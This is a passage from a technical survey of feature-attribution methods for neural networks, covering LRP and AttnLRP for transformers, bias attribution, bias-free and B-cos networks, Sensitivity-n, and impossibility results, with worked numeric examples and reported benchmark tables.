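The drawback of holding the standard deviation fixed is that the scores leave out each feature's effect on it. In the example, raising x3 slightly from 1 would raise the first output, because the numbers would be less spread out. The true gradient includes this effect and gives x3 a positive score. With the standard deviation fixed, x3 affects the output only through the mean that the layer subtracts, so its score is negative.

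RMSNorm, a simpler variant, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. Gradient times input also sums to zero here. If the divisor is held fixed, each output depends only on its own input, so for the input (3, 2, 1), the first output is 1.39 and x1 receives the full attribution.

### Attention

An attention layer mixes information between tokens. For each token, the layer scores every token available to it, usually by taking the dot product of the first token's "query" vector and the second token's "key" vector. Softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors.

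Suppose there are two tokens with scores of 1.10 and 0, so that their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If their values are the single numbers 4 and 8, the output is 0.75·4 + 0.25·8 = 5. With a relevance of 5 to divide, three methods give

| Method | Values | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3 and 2 | −0.82 and 0 | 4.18 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 3 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 5 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 and 1 | −0.41 and 0 | 2.09 |

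Gradient times input assigns the whole output to the values and then assigns additional relevance to the scores. Each score is the product of a query and a key, and the method assigns the full −0.82 to each of them, so the error doubles and the sum becomes 3.35. Ali and colleagues derive the general form of this error as twice the covariance between the scores and the values, with the attention weights as probabilities.

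They propose holding the attention weights fixed as well. The sum is then exact, but no relevance reaches the queries and keys, so the explanation can't show why the layer attended to a token. In the example, equal scores would have produced an output of 6. The first token's higher score moved weight from the value 8 to the value 4, which lowered the output to 5, but that score receives no relevance.

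Ali and colleagues tested both changes on models for text, molecules and handwritten digits. On film reviews and digits, the modified method's scores summed to nearly the model's output, while the sums from gradient times input were far off. On the digits, the gradient times input sums tended to fall as the output rose. Ali and colleagues attributed the small gaps that remained with the modified method to biases in the linear layers.

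They also started from an empty input, added tokens or molecule parts in order of relevance, and recorded the average probability of the correct class:

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotions in tweets | BACE molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviation fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
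| Both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Holding both fixed gave the best result on all nine datasets, but most of the gain came from the change to layer normalization. Fixing only the attention weights made the result slightly worse on IMDB and BACE.

### AttnLRP and the constant inside softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) is designed to let relevance reach the queries and keys. Its rule for products conserves relevance by giving half to each factor, much as DeepLIFT's product rule does with a zero reference. In the example, the two products of weight and value are 3 and 2, so the weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values.

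The next step passes the weights' relevance back through softmax. If pi is the weight computed from score qi, and Ri is that weight's relevance, the rule is

relevance of score i = qi · (Ri − pi · Σ Rj)

For the first score, this is 1.10·(1.5 − 0.75·2.5) = −0.41. The negative sign is reasonable, since this score lowered the output. But the weights have a relevance of 2.5 and the scores receive −0.41, so 2.91 is missing.

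The missing relevance goes to a constant in the linear approximation behind the rule. AttnLRP approximates each weight as a sum of slopes times scores plus a remainder:

first weight: 0.75 = 0.21 + 0.54

second weight: 0.25 = −0.21 + 0.46

The remainders, 0.54 and 0.46, aren't assigned to any score. They account for 0.54/0.75 of the first weight's relevance and 0.46/0.25 of the second's, 2.91 in total. Achtibat and colleagues defend including such a constant by pointing out that softmax over N scores returns 1/N when all the scores are zero. The constant is also 1/N whenever the scores are all equal, but it generally changes when they differ, as it does here.

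Dropping the constant would restore the sum, but the denominators would then be 0.21 and −0.21. If the scores were equal, the denominators would be zero. Achtibat and colleagues report severe numerical instability in most methods that enforce conservation here. The same problem arises when LRP drops an ordinary bias.

How the relevance is divided among the scores also depends on an arbitrary zero point. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevances from −0.41 and 0 to −0.79 and 0.38, which still sum to −0.41.

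For normalization layers, AttnLRP holds the divisor fixed, as Ali and colleagues do. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. In 2024 they tested the whole method on several vision transformers and on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, which have long since been superseded. They reported that it gave more faithful explanations than the alternatives and took about as much computation as a single backward pass.

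### LRP for language models since 2025

In their 2025 work on language models, Arras and colleagues used the verb-form test described earlier to compare AttnLRP with the version of LRP that holds attention weights fixed. In each of the roughly 28,500 Wikipedia sentences, a noun that differs in number from the subject comes between the subject and the verb, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The next table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens when the model chose the right verb form. ALTI-Logit is a related method that traces relevance through attention but stops at the feed-forward layers.

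| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |
| LRP, attention weights fixed | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 87% | 69% |
| Gradient size | 78% | 59% | 28% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 26% | 37% |
| Random scores | 8% | 28% | 24% |

AttnLRP did better than LRP on BERT and Llama but worse on GPT-2, and the ranking was the same for the larger models in each family. Arras and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. Conservation doesn't explain it, because AttnLRP loses relevance in softmax on all three. On GPT-2, gradient times input did no better than random scores.

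According to a footnote in the paper, LRP's token scores sum exactly to the model's output only if all biases are zero, and programmers can test their code by setting them to zero. This test works when the attention weights are fixed. With AttnLRP, the scores would not sum to the output even in a correct program, because setting the biases to zero doesn't remove the constant in softmax.

BERT and GPT-2 have biases in their linear layers and a learned shift in layer normalization, but some language models have neither. Llama 3.2 has no biases in its linear layers and uses RMSNorm, which has no shift. LRP with fixed attention weights should therefore conserve relevance on Llama 3.2 without any special setting, apart from errors due to rounding and any stabilizer. Newer models vary, but anyone with access to a model's weights can check its parameter list for biases and shifts.

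Arras and colleagues also show that AttnLRP needs no special backward pass. To split the relevance of a product a·b equally, a programmer can write it as

0.5·a·b + detach(0.5·a·b)

The value is still a·b, but the gradient is half as large, so gradient times input gives each factor half of the relevance. The softmax rule needs no change because it is already gradient times input. This ran almost twice as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT-base and about 1.5 times as fast on Llama 3.2 1B.

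*DynamicLRP*, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), works on the graph of operations that PyTorch and similar libraries record for computing gradients. Using this graph should make it harder to miss operations written as function calls, the problem that affected Captum's hooks, though each kind of operation still needs a rule. The method normally waits until an operation has received all of its relevance from later operations before passing any on.

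Totals may also disagree because of how position information is counted. Some transformers add a vector for each position to the token's own vector, and that position vector is the same whatever the word is. Ali and colleagues summed relevance over the combined vectors, so their totals included the share from position. If only the words counted as features, the position vectors would receive relevance much as biases do. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes positional attribution as the missing ingredient in explaining transformers.

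Some applications don't use the sum. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the gradient-times-input form of AttnLRP to transformers that forecast time series. It averages the absolute relevance of each input over many samples to estimate how strongly the forecast depends on that input. Taking absolute values removes the cancellation between positive and negative scores, so these averages wouldn't sum to the forecast even if the relevances did.

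## Attributing to biases, or training without them

Dropping biases from a denominator, or spreading them evenly over the inputs, restores additivity but mixes the biases' share into the feature scores, where a user can't see it. Alternatives include giving the biases their own scores and training a network without biases.

### Full gradients

On the example network, the identity with bias terms gives 6 and 3 for the inputs and −2 and 1 for the biases, for a total of 8. Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting both groups together. What they call the full gradient consists of the gradient for each input, here (3, 3), and the contribution of each bias, here (−2, 1). These four numbers stay the same as long as the same hidden units are active. At the input (4, 2), for instance, they still give the correct output:

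3·4 + 3·2 − 2 + 1 = 17

The list of biases has to include constants that aren't labeled as biases in the code. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the stored averages in batch normalization often act as biases that are much larger than the explicit ones, so listing only the explicit biases could miss most of the attribution lost to bias terms.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed out that others had already treated biases as inputs with their own scores. The reviewer also doubted that people could use the long explanation this produces. In a large network, it falls somewhere between a heatmap and a printout of every unit's activation.

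### Why input scores alone fall short

Srinivas and Fleuret justify the longer list with an impossibility result. They consider two properties that people might want from a set of input scores:

- Weak dependence: within a region where the network follows one linear formula, the scores are the same for every input and depend only on that formula's weights and constant.
- Completeness: some rule recovers f(x) from the scores and the input x. Adding up the scores is one such rule, but any other is allowed.

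(The recovery rule must be the same for every network. Otherwise, as another reviewer noted, f itself could serve as the rule, and any scores would be complete.)

No method for scoring inputs can, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and a rule that recovers the output from the scores and the input x. With D features, a network's linear formula in a region has D weights and one constant, or D + 1 numbers. Weak dependence makes the scores a function of these numbers alone. Since there are only D scores, some two networks with different formulas in the region must have the same scores. For any x in the region, the recovery rule then receives the same scores and the same x for both networks, so it must return the same output. Two linear formulas that agree throughout a region are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

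Plain gradients satisfy weak dependence. At the input (2, 1), the example network and its version without biases both have the gradient (3, 3), but the first outputs 8 and the second outputs 9, so no rule can recover both outputs from the input and gradient alone.

The counting step assumes that the scores change continuously with the weights and the constant, though the proof doesn't state this. Without continuity, two numbers could be stored as one by interleaving their digits. Nobody would want such scores, so this gap hardly matters in practice.

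The result has two exceptions. In a ReLU network without biases, the constant is always zero, so D scores are enough. And if completeness means that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the constant cancels when the input x and the reference x′ lie in the same linear region.

How much the result matters depends on whether one wants weak dependence, which integrated gradients lacks. With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives x1 and x2 in the example network scores of 2.33 and 1.67 at (1, 1), and 29.33 and 28.67 at (10, 10). The local formula is the same at both points, and at each point the two features have equal values and equal gradients. Yet x1 scores 40% more than x2 at the first point and only 2% more at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret consider this kind of change counterintuitive, but it reflects a real fact about the network. Hidden unit 1 is off for a third of the way from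 the reference to (1, 1), but only a thirtieth of the way to (10, 10).

Weak dependence can also make scores jump when a tiny change in the input switches a unit on, as in Shrikumar and colleagues' example of a ReLU with a bias of −10. For this reason, the first reviewer wasn't convinced that it is desirable.

### Turning bias scores into a heatmap

Users of image classifiers usually want one number per pixel. A convolutional layer applies the same bias at every position in the image, but the gradient varies by position, so the bias's contributions form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret's heatmap method, FullGrad, starts with the map of gradient times input and one bias map for every channel of every convolutional layer. It then takes absolute values, rescales each map from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, and adds the maps together. It leaves out the biases of fully connected layers,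 which have no position in the image.

The contributions sum to f(x) before this processing but not after it. In the example, taking absolute values alone raises the total from 8 to 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12. Rescaling then turns the input scores of 6 and 3 into 1 and 0, so x2 seems to have no effect. Rescaling also gives a channel whose contributions never exceed 0.001 as much weight as one whose contributions reach 10. Srinivas and Fleuret describe the heatmap as an approximation and note that the same impossibility result applies to it as to any other heatmap.

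Keeping the signs causes a different problem, because an input can then get a negative total even though raising it raises the output. The first reviewer gave the example y = 10 − ReLU(b − x). With b = 5 and x = 2, the output is 7, and the contributions are 10 from the outer constant, −5 from b and 2 from x. Placing the −5 at the position of x would give that position a total of −3.

FullGrad did well in two tests. In the first, Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the lowest-scoring pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the output changed less with FullGrad's scores than with those of Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and other methods. In the second, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing the pixels FullGrad scored highest lowered the classifier's accuracy the most. Both tests use only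 the order of the scores. In a third test, which required turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, FullGrad did better when the signs were kept, but keeping them made it do worse on the first two tests. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend choosing the processing to suit the application.

The biases may not be the reason FullGrad's heatmaps are good. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* replaced the bias contributions with each hidden unit's activation times its gradient and obtained better heatmaps. It also points out that FullGrad gives too much weight to coarse maps, because deeper layers have lower resolution but more channels.

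### Sending each bias's share down to the inputs

Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, distribute the biases' total over the input features. Their algorithm, bias back-propagation, runs alongside the ordinary gradient computation:

1. Start at the output with the output unit's bias.
2. Split the amount that each unit holds among the units that feed into it, using shares that sum to 1.
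3. Add each lower unit's own bias contribution to the amount it has received.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 down to the input layer, where there is no bias left to add.

Nothing is lost, so the amounts the inputs receive sum to the constant in the local formula, which is −1 in the example. Adding these amounts to the gradient-times-input scores gives a total of f(x).

Wang and colleagues propose three ways to choose the shares. The first treats a bias as a correction for the contributions of the unit's inputs. If the bias is negative, the positive contributions were presumably too large, so the inputs with the largest contributions receive most of it. If the bias is positive, most of it goes to the inputs with the most negative contributions. The share of input i is proportional to

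exp(−sign(b) · wi·ai / T)

where T controls how even the split is. Unlike with an even split, inputs that contribute zero receive nothing. The other two rules base the shares on how much each input contributes through the gradient term.

In the example, the output unit has no bias, so the algorithm only has to split the hidden units' contributions of −2 and 1. With T = 1, the value that Wang and colleagues used, the first rule gives

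| | Amount to split | Contributions of x1 and x2 | To x1 | To x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit 1 | −2 | 2 and 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Hidden unit 2 | 1 | 2 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Total | −1 | | −0.95 | −0.05 |

The final scores are 6 − 0.95 = 5.05 and 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, which sum to 8.

However, the exponential makes the shares depend on the scale of the contributions inside a unit. Dividing the weights and bias of hidden unit 2 by 10 and multiplying its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but the contributions inside the unit become 0.2 and −0.1. The split is then nearly even, and the final scores become 5.43 and 2.57. Multiplying the weights and bias by 10 and dividing the output weight by 10 instead gives scores of 5 and 3.

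### Can a constant say anything about a feature?

One objection is that a constant carries no information about individual features. In the local formula 3x1 + 3x2 − 1, the −1 stays the same however x1 and x2 change within the region, so any way of dividing it between them looks arbitrary.

Wang and colleagues reply that although the constant is a single number, it depends on the weights, the biases and which units are active throughout the network. It therefore varies with the input. In the example, it is −1 at (2, 1), where both hidden units are on, and +1 at (0, 0.25), where only unit 2 is on.

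They tested how much this variation matters by splitting each trained classifier's local formula into its two parts and predicting the class from one part alone. The next table gives the accuracy on two sets of small photographs and one set of clothing images. The last column is for networks trained without biases.

| Dataset | Whole formula | Without the constant | Constant only | Trained without biases |
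|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% | 62.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% | 94.1% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on the first and third datasets, and 1% on the second. The constant therefore carries a lot of information about which image the network received, and an explanation that ignores it can miss the reason for a prediction. But the experiment doesn't show which pixels should get the credit. The constant changes only when units switch on or off, and bias back-propagation divides it according to the contributions at the current input, without accounting for which features made the units switch.

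Wang and colleagues also argue that their heatmaps complement those from gradients. On ImageNet, the gradient method didn't highlight 55% to 59% of the top 10% of pixels by bias score, depending on the rule. If the gradient method also highlighted 10% of the pixels, it would miss 90% of a random selection, so the two kinds of heatmap overlap far more than chance would predict. In a test that changed one handwritten digit into another, bias back-propagation performed about as well as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

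They also ran the algorithm with the biases of some layers set to zero. Biases in the lower layers mostly added noise to the heatmaps, while those in deeper layers highlighted larger features, such as the heads of dogs and birds.

### Training without biases

Without its biases, the example network outputs 9 at (2, 1), which equals the sum of its gradient-times-input scores. In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove that these scores equal the integrated gradients scores with an all-zero reference. They call networks of this kind X-DNNs.

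The proof starts from homogeneity, the property that f(αx) = α·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to xi gives

α · ∂f/∂xi (αx) = α · ∂f/∂xi (x)

The two factors of α cancel, so the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. Every point on the line from zero to x has the form αx, so the average gradient along the line is the gradient at x, and integrated gradients reduces to xi · ∂f/∂xi. In the example network without its biases, both hidden units are on from the start of the line.

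Hesse and colleagues extend this to functions for which f(αx) = α^k · f(x), with k at least 1. For these functions, integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. The product x1·x2 has k = 2, which is why integrated gradients gave each feature one half at (1, 1), while gradient times input gives each 1.

Hesse and colleagues mainly wanted to make attribution faster. Developers can train a network to avoid relying on certain features by penalizing those features' attributions, but this requires computing attributions at every training step. An X-DNN needs only one gradient per input for this, while integrated gradients needs many. They tested the approach on medical survey data, training each network on data from only 100 people to predict who would be alive ten years later. A penalty that favored using few features worked better with the X-DNN's scores than with other methods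 that need a single gradient. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples its references, needed about 32 samples to match the X-DNN and did slightly better with more. On a ResNet-50, computing 32 samples at each step would make training about 130 times slower than with an X-DNN.

### What removing the biases costs

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy is how often the correct label is among a network's five highest-scoring labels. The last column gives the average relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients, first with biases and then without.

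| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Without biases | Difference between the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% → 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% → 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% → 0.0% |

The remaining differences come from the limited number of steps in integrated gradients. Without biases, VGG16 makes 2% more errors and ResNet-50 makes 19% more, so Hesse and colleagues' description of the loss of accuracy as marginal is fair for VGG16 but not for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues' networks lost about 4 percentage points of accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing whether a particular model can do without biases.

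Deleting the biases from a trained network is riskier. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* removed them from more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Performance collapsed in all the networks with batch normalization. Of those without it, only CaffeNet lost more than 1%. Two networks were then trained further. VGG-16 fully recovered its original performance, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it. The attribution scores at every layer then summed to the output. ResNet-50's signed heatmaps became more accurate, but the best heatmaps obtainable from the network did not improve.

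A network without biases also has to output zero when its input is all zeros. An insurance model of this kind would output a premium of zero for an applicant whose features were all zero, and a softmax classifier would give every class the same probability for such an input, even if some classes are much more common. The reference input is also fixed at zero, although Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that other references can suit some tasks better.

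Homogeneity can be an advantage for images. Multiplying every pixel value by 0.3 multiplies all the class scores by 0.3, so their order stays the same. When Hesse and colleagues reduced the contrast of ImageNet photographs this way, the bias-free AlexNet's accuracy didn't change, while the ordinary AlexNet's fell sharply.

### B-cos networks

A bias-free ReLU network has scores that add up, but its heatmaps can still be hard to read. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, change the units themselves to make the weights resemble the patterns they respond to. A B-cos unit computes

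(ŵ·x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights scaled to length 1, and the cosine measures how closely the input points in the same direction. With B = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With a larger B, the unit responds weakly unless its weights and input are well aligned. Its output can't exceed the length of the input, and reaches that length only if the weights and input point in the same direction. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights toward patterns typical of that class.

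For a given input, the cosine factor is just a number, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers together gives a single matrix W(x), and

f(x) = W(x)·x

Each feature's contribution is its weight in W(x) times its value, and the contributions sum exactly to the output. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the design to graph neural networks, notes that ReLU networks can be rewritten similarly, but that their weights generally don't align with the input in this way.

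The matrix summarizes the output exactly, but it doesn't describe how the output would change with the input. For example, if a single unit has B = 2 and weights in the direction (1, 2), then at the input (2, 1) the cosine between the weights and the input is 0.8 and the output is 1.43.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 0.72 | 0.72 | 1.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 1.14 | 1.43 |

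(The first row doesn't quite add up because of rounding.) The B-cos contributions hold the cosine fixed. The gradient also includes each feature's effect on the cosine, and raising x1 would turn the input away from the weights. Because the unit is homogeneous, Hesse and colleagues' proof implies that integrated gradients with a zero reference agrees with the second row.

*SIC* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classification, argues that B-cos explanations satisfy Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms, but it assumes that W(x) stays fixed while x is being explained. This treats the network as a linear model, for which the axioms are easy to satisfy, and ignores how the cosine changes with the input.

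The 2022 networks by Böhle and colleagues have no biases in their layers and no batch normalization. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), Böhle, Singh and colleagues restored normalization in a form that adds no constants once training is over. They found that biases would improve accuracy only slightly, and their best models exceeded 80% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

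During training, the 2022 version still adds one constant bias outside the layers, to the class scores before a sigmoid turns them into probabilities. The contributions sum to the score without this bias, so explaining the probability requires accounting for the bias separately.

The image encoding can also bring constants back. Böhle and colleagues encode each pixel as its red, green and blue values and 1 minus each of them. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it can receive a nonzero score, which gradient times input can't give it in the usual encoding. But a red value r and its counterpart 1 − r always sum to 1, so an ordinary linear layer that gives both the same weight adds a fixed amount whatever the color, just as a bias would. The explanation then includes that amount in the pixel's score.

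Later work applies the design to existing models. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models. It says it removes the biases instead of attributing to them because the weights alone give an incomplete explanation and including the bias term is "highly nontrivial". *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the approach to image generators. *B-cosification* (2024) treats a standard image network as a B-cos network with B = 1 and added biases, and compares two ways of removing the biases. One shrinks them gradually during further training. The other, which is simpler and worked well, sets them to zero at once and then trains the network to recover its accuracy.

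## What a correct sum shows about an explanation

Adjusting a finished set of scores so that they add up takes much less work than training a network without biases. On the example network, the gradient-times-input scores are 6 and 3, and the output is 8. Subtracting 0.5 from each score gives 5.5 and 2.5, which sum to 8. Scores of 100 and −92 also have the correct sum, as do scores of 4 and 4, which a program could return without using the weights.

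A heatmap of an ordinary photograph can contain 50,000 scores, and additivity constrains only their sum. All but one of the scores could be arbitrary, as long as the last is set to make the total correct. To evaluate the scores, researchers usually remove features and compare the change in the output with those features' scores.

### Removing features from the example

Suppose that removing a feature means setting it to zero. The example network outputs 8 at (2, 1), 2 at (0, 1), 5 at (2, 0) and 1 at (0, 0). The next table compares the drops in the output with the drops that three sets of scores predict:

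| Removed | Actual drop | Gradient times input (6, 3) | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT (5, 2) | Equal split (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| x2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

The gradient times input scores don't sum to either total, 8 or 7, but they correctly predict the effect of removing either feature alone. The complete scores, 5 and 2, correctly predict only the effect of removing both. The equal split is additive in LRP's sense but predicts none of these effects correctly.

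Gradient times input is accurate here because removing one feature doesn't push either hidden unit below its threshold, so the formula 3x1 + 3x2 − 1 still holds. At (2, 2), the method gives attributions of 6 and 6, but removing x1 lowers the output by only 5, from 11 to 6, because hidden unit 2 switches off.

No pair of scores can match all three rows, since 6 + 3 isn't 7. The two features interact in hidden unit 1, which has a bias of −1. Starting from (0, 0), either feature alone adds 2 to the weighted sum, but the first 1 only cancels the bias, so the unit's output rises by 1. Once one feature is present, the other raises it by the full 2. A feature's effect therefore depends on whether it arrives first or second:

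| Order | Effect of x1 | Effect of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first | 5 − 1 = 4 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 7 |
| x2 first | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 7 |
| Average (Shapley values) | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Shapley's rule averages a feature's effect over all possible orders of adding the features. In each order, the effects sum to the whole change from 1 to 8, so the averages do too. Removing one feature from the full input measures only its effect when added last, which is why the results, 6 and 3, sum to 9 instead of 7.

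Features can also interact without biases. In the bias-free version of the network, the scores of 6 and 3 sum exactly to the output. But removing x1 lowers the output by 5, not 6, and the Shapley values are 5.5 and 3.5.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned this comparison into a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set of n features, their scores sum to the drop in the output when those features are set to zero. In the first table above, the first two rows test Sensitivity-1 and the last row tests Sensitivity-2. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is completeness with an all-zero reference.

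"Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks" examines gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP's epsilon rule, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and Occlusion-1, which scores each feature by the effect of removing it alone. According to the paper's proposition, these methods satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the data in question. In that case, all five give the same scores.

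The proof uses Sensitivity-n for n = 1 and n = 2. Sensitivity-1 requires each feature's score to equal the effect of removing that feature. Sensitivity-2 then requires the effect of removing two features together to equal the sum of their separate effects. Ancona and colleagues argue that in a nonlinear model, some pair of features must violate this equality, as x1 and x2 do in the example.

That claim is slightly too strong. The function x1² + x2² isn't linear, but at (1, 2) removing x1 lowers it by 1, removing x2 lowers it by 4, and removing both lowers it by 5. Integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 both give scores of 1 and 4, which pass every test. Interactions between features are what prevent scores from passing every test, and a nonlinear function doesn't necessarily have any.

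No method passes on a typical network, so Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one comes. For about a thousand inputs per dataset, they drew 100 random sets of n features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the drops in the output. They repeated this for values of n from 1 to about 80% of the features.

Occlusion-1 was best at identifying the few most important features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, they recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. One handwritten zero illustrates the difference. Removing pixels in Occlusion-1's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, the order from integrated gradients had the larger effect. Other results depended on the network:

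| Data and network | Result |
|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected network with tanh | Gradient times input came closer to Occlusion-1 than the other gradient-based methods did |
| Photographs, Inception V3 | All the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output |
| Film reviews, shallow network | All methods agreed, with nearly perfect correlation for almost every n |

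These correlations can't detect a wrong total. Among sets of the same size n, adding 1 to every score adds n to every sum, which doesn't change the correlation. Neither does multiplying all the scores by a positive number. The pairs (6, 3), (5.5, 2.5) and (5, 2) differ only by a constant, so they would give the same correlation. The experiments therefore test how a method divides the total among the features, which additivity doesn't determine.

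A related measure for language models has a similar limitation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the summed scores of a set of text sources as a prediction of the effect of removing those sources. It compares the ranking of the predictions with the ranking of the actual effects, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the result.

### What complete scores can fail to reveal

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study whether attributions help people infer how a model behaves. They consider methods that satisfy both completeness and the linearity property defined earlier, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. They prove that these methods can fail to do better than random guessing for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks.

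Adding one unit to the example network shows how this can happen. Let the new network compute

y − 10·ReLU(x1 − 2)

where y is the old output. The new unit outputs zero whenever x1 is at most 2, so it has no effect anywhere between (0, 0) and (2, 1). Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values still give 5 and 2. But raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 raises the old network's output from 8 to 8.3 and lowers the new network's output from 8 to 7.3. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two networks apart, so any rule for deciding whether a slightly higher x1 would raise the output gives the same answer for both, and is wrong for one of them.

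Linearity extends this argument to many methods. Under a linear method, the new network's scores are the old scores plus the scores for the added term. That term depends only on x1 and is zero at both the reference and the input, so completeness requires its scores to sum to zero. If the method gives x2 no credit for a term that doesn't contain x2, then x1's score for that term must also be zero.

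This matters for recourse, which is advice on how to change a decision. Suppose an insurance model's complete scores attribute 200 dollars of a premium to an applicant's debt. The scores are relative to the reference applicant and don't show whether paying off the next 500 dollars of debt would lower the premium. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it. Here, that means running the model with 500 dollars less debt.

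The theorem assumes that the class of models is rich enough to contain functions with such bends. It is also a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients performs at chance on a typical trained network. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is a different claim. The theorem concerns what people can't learn from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity, as those from integrated gradients do.

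Researchers have drawn different lessons from it. *Prospector Heads* (2024), a method for explaining large models, deliberately avoids both properties, so the scores for the tokens in a text don't have to sum to a class prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep linearity but drop completeness and sensitivity. In the simplest version of their framework, with two inputs between 0 and 1, an input's score is the model's average output over all values of the other input, with the scored input held at its actual value. An input that has no effect on the output can therefore get a nonzero score. For a model that returns x1, the scores at (1, 1) are 1 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

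*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proposes scoring groups instead. For the example network, a list of the effects of removing x1, x2 and the pair (6, 3 and 7) would leave nothing out. But a complete list for 20 features would need more than a million entries, so any practical method has to choose which groups to score.

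Giving up additivity doesn't guarantee a more informative explanation. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. The plain gradient, which isn't additive, is also uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative.

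Scores that pass every removal test can still mislead someone who asks about the data instead of the model. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus noise, a second measures only the noise, and a model computes x1 − x2 to recover the signal. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 1, the inputs are 4 and 1 and the output is 3. The scores are 4 and −1, which sum to 3 and satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n, but the second sensor has no statistical association with the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such inputs suppressor variables and criticizes Shapley values, integrated gradients and LRP for giving them importance. The criticism is fair if the scores are supposed to identify inputs related to the target, but −1 is correct as a description of the model, which subtracts x2.

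### Benchmarks of faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reflects the model's behavior. Most tests of faithfulness remove features, and the results depend on what replaces those features. In Ancona and colleagues' digit experiments, pixels ranged from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes, so "removing" a pixel by setting it to 0 turned it mid-gray. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues point out that replacing pixels with black favors explanations that highlight bright areas and miss, for example, a dark dog. They instead look for the smallest change to the highlighted features that alters the predicted class.

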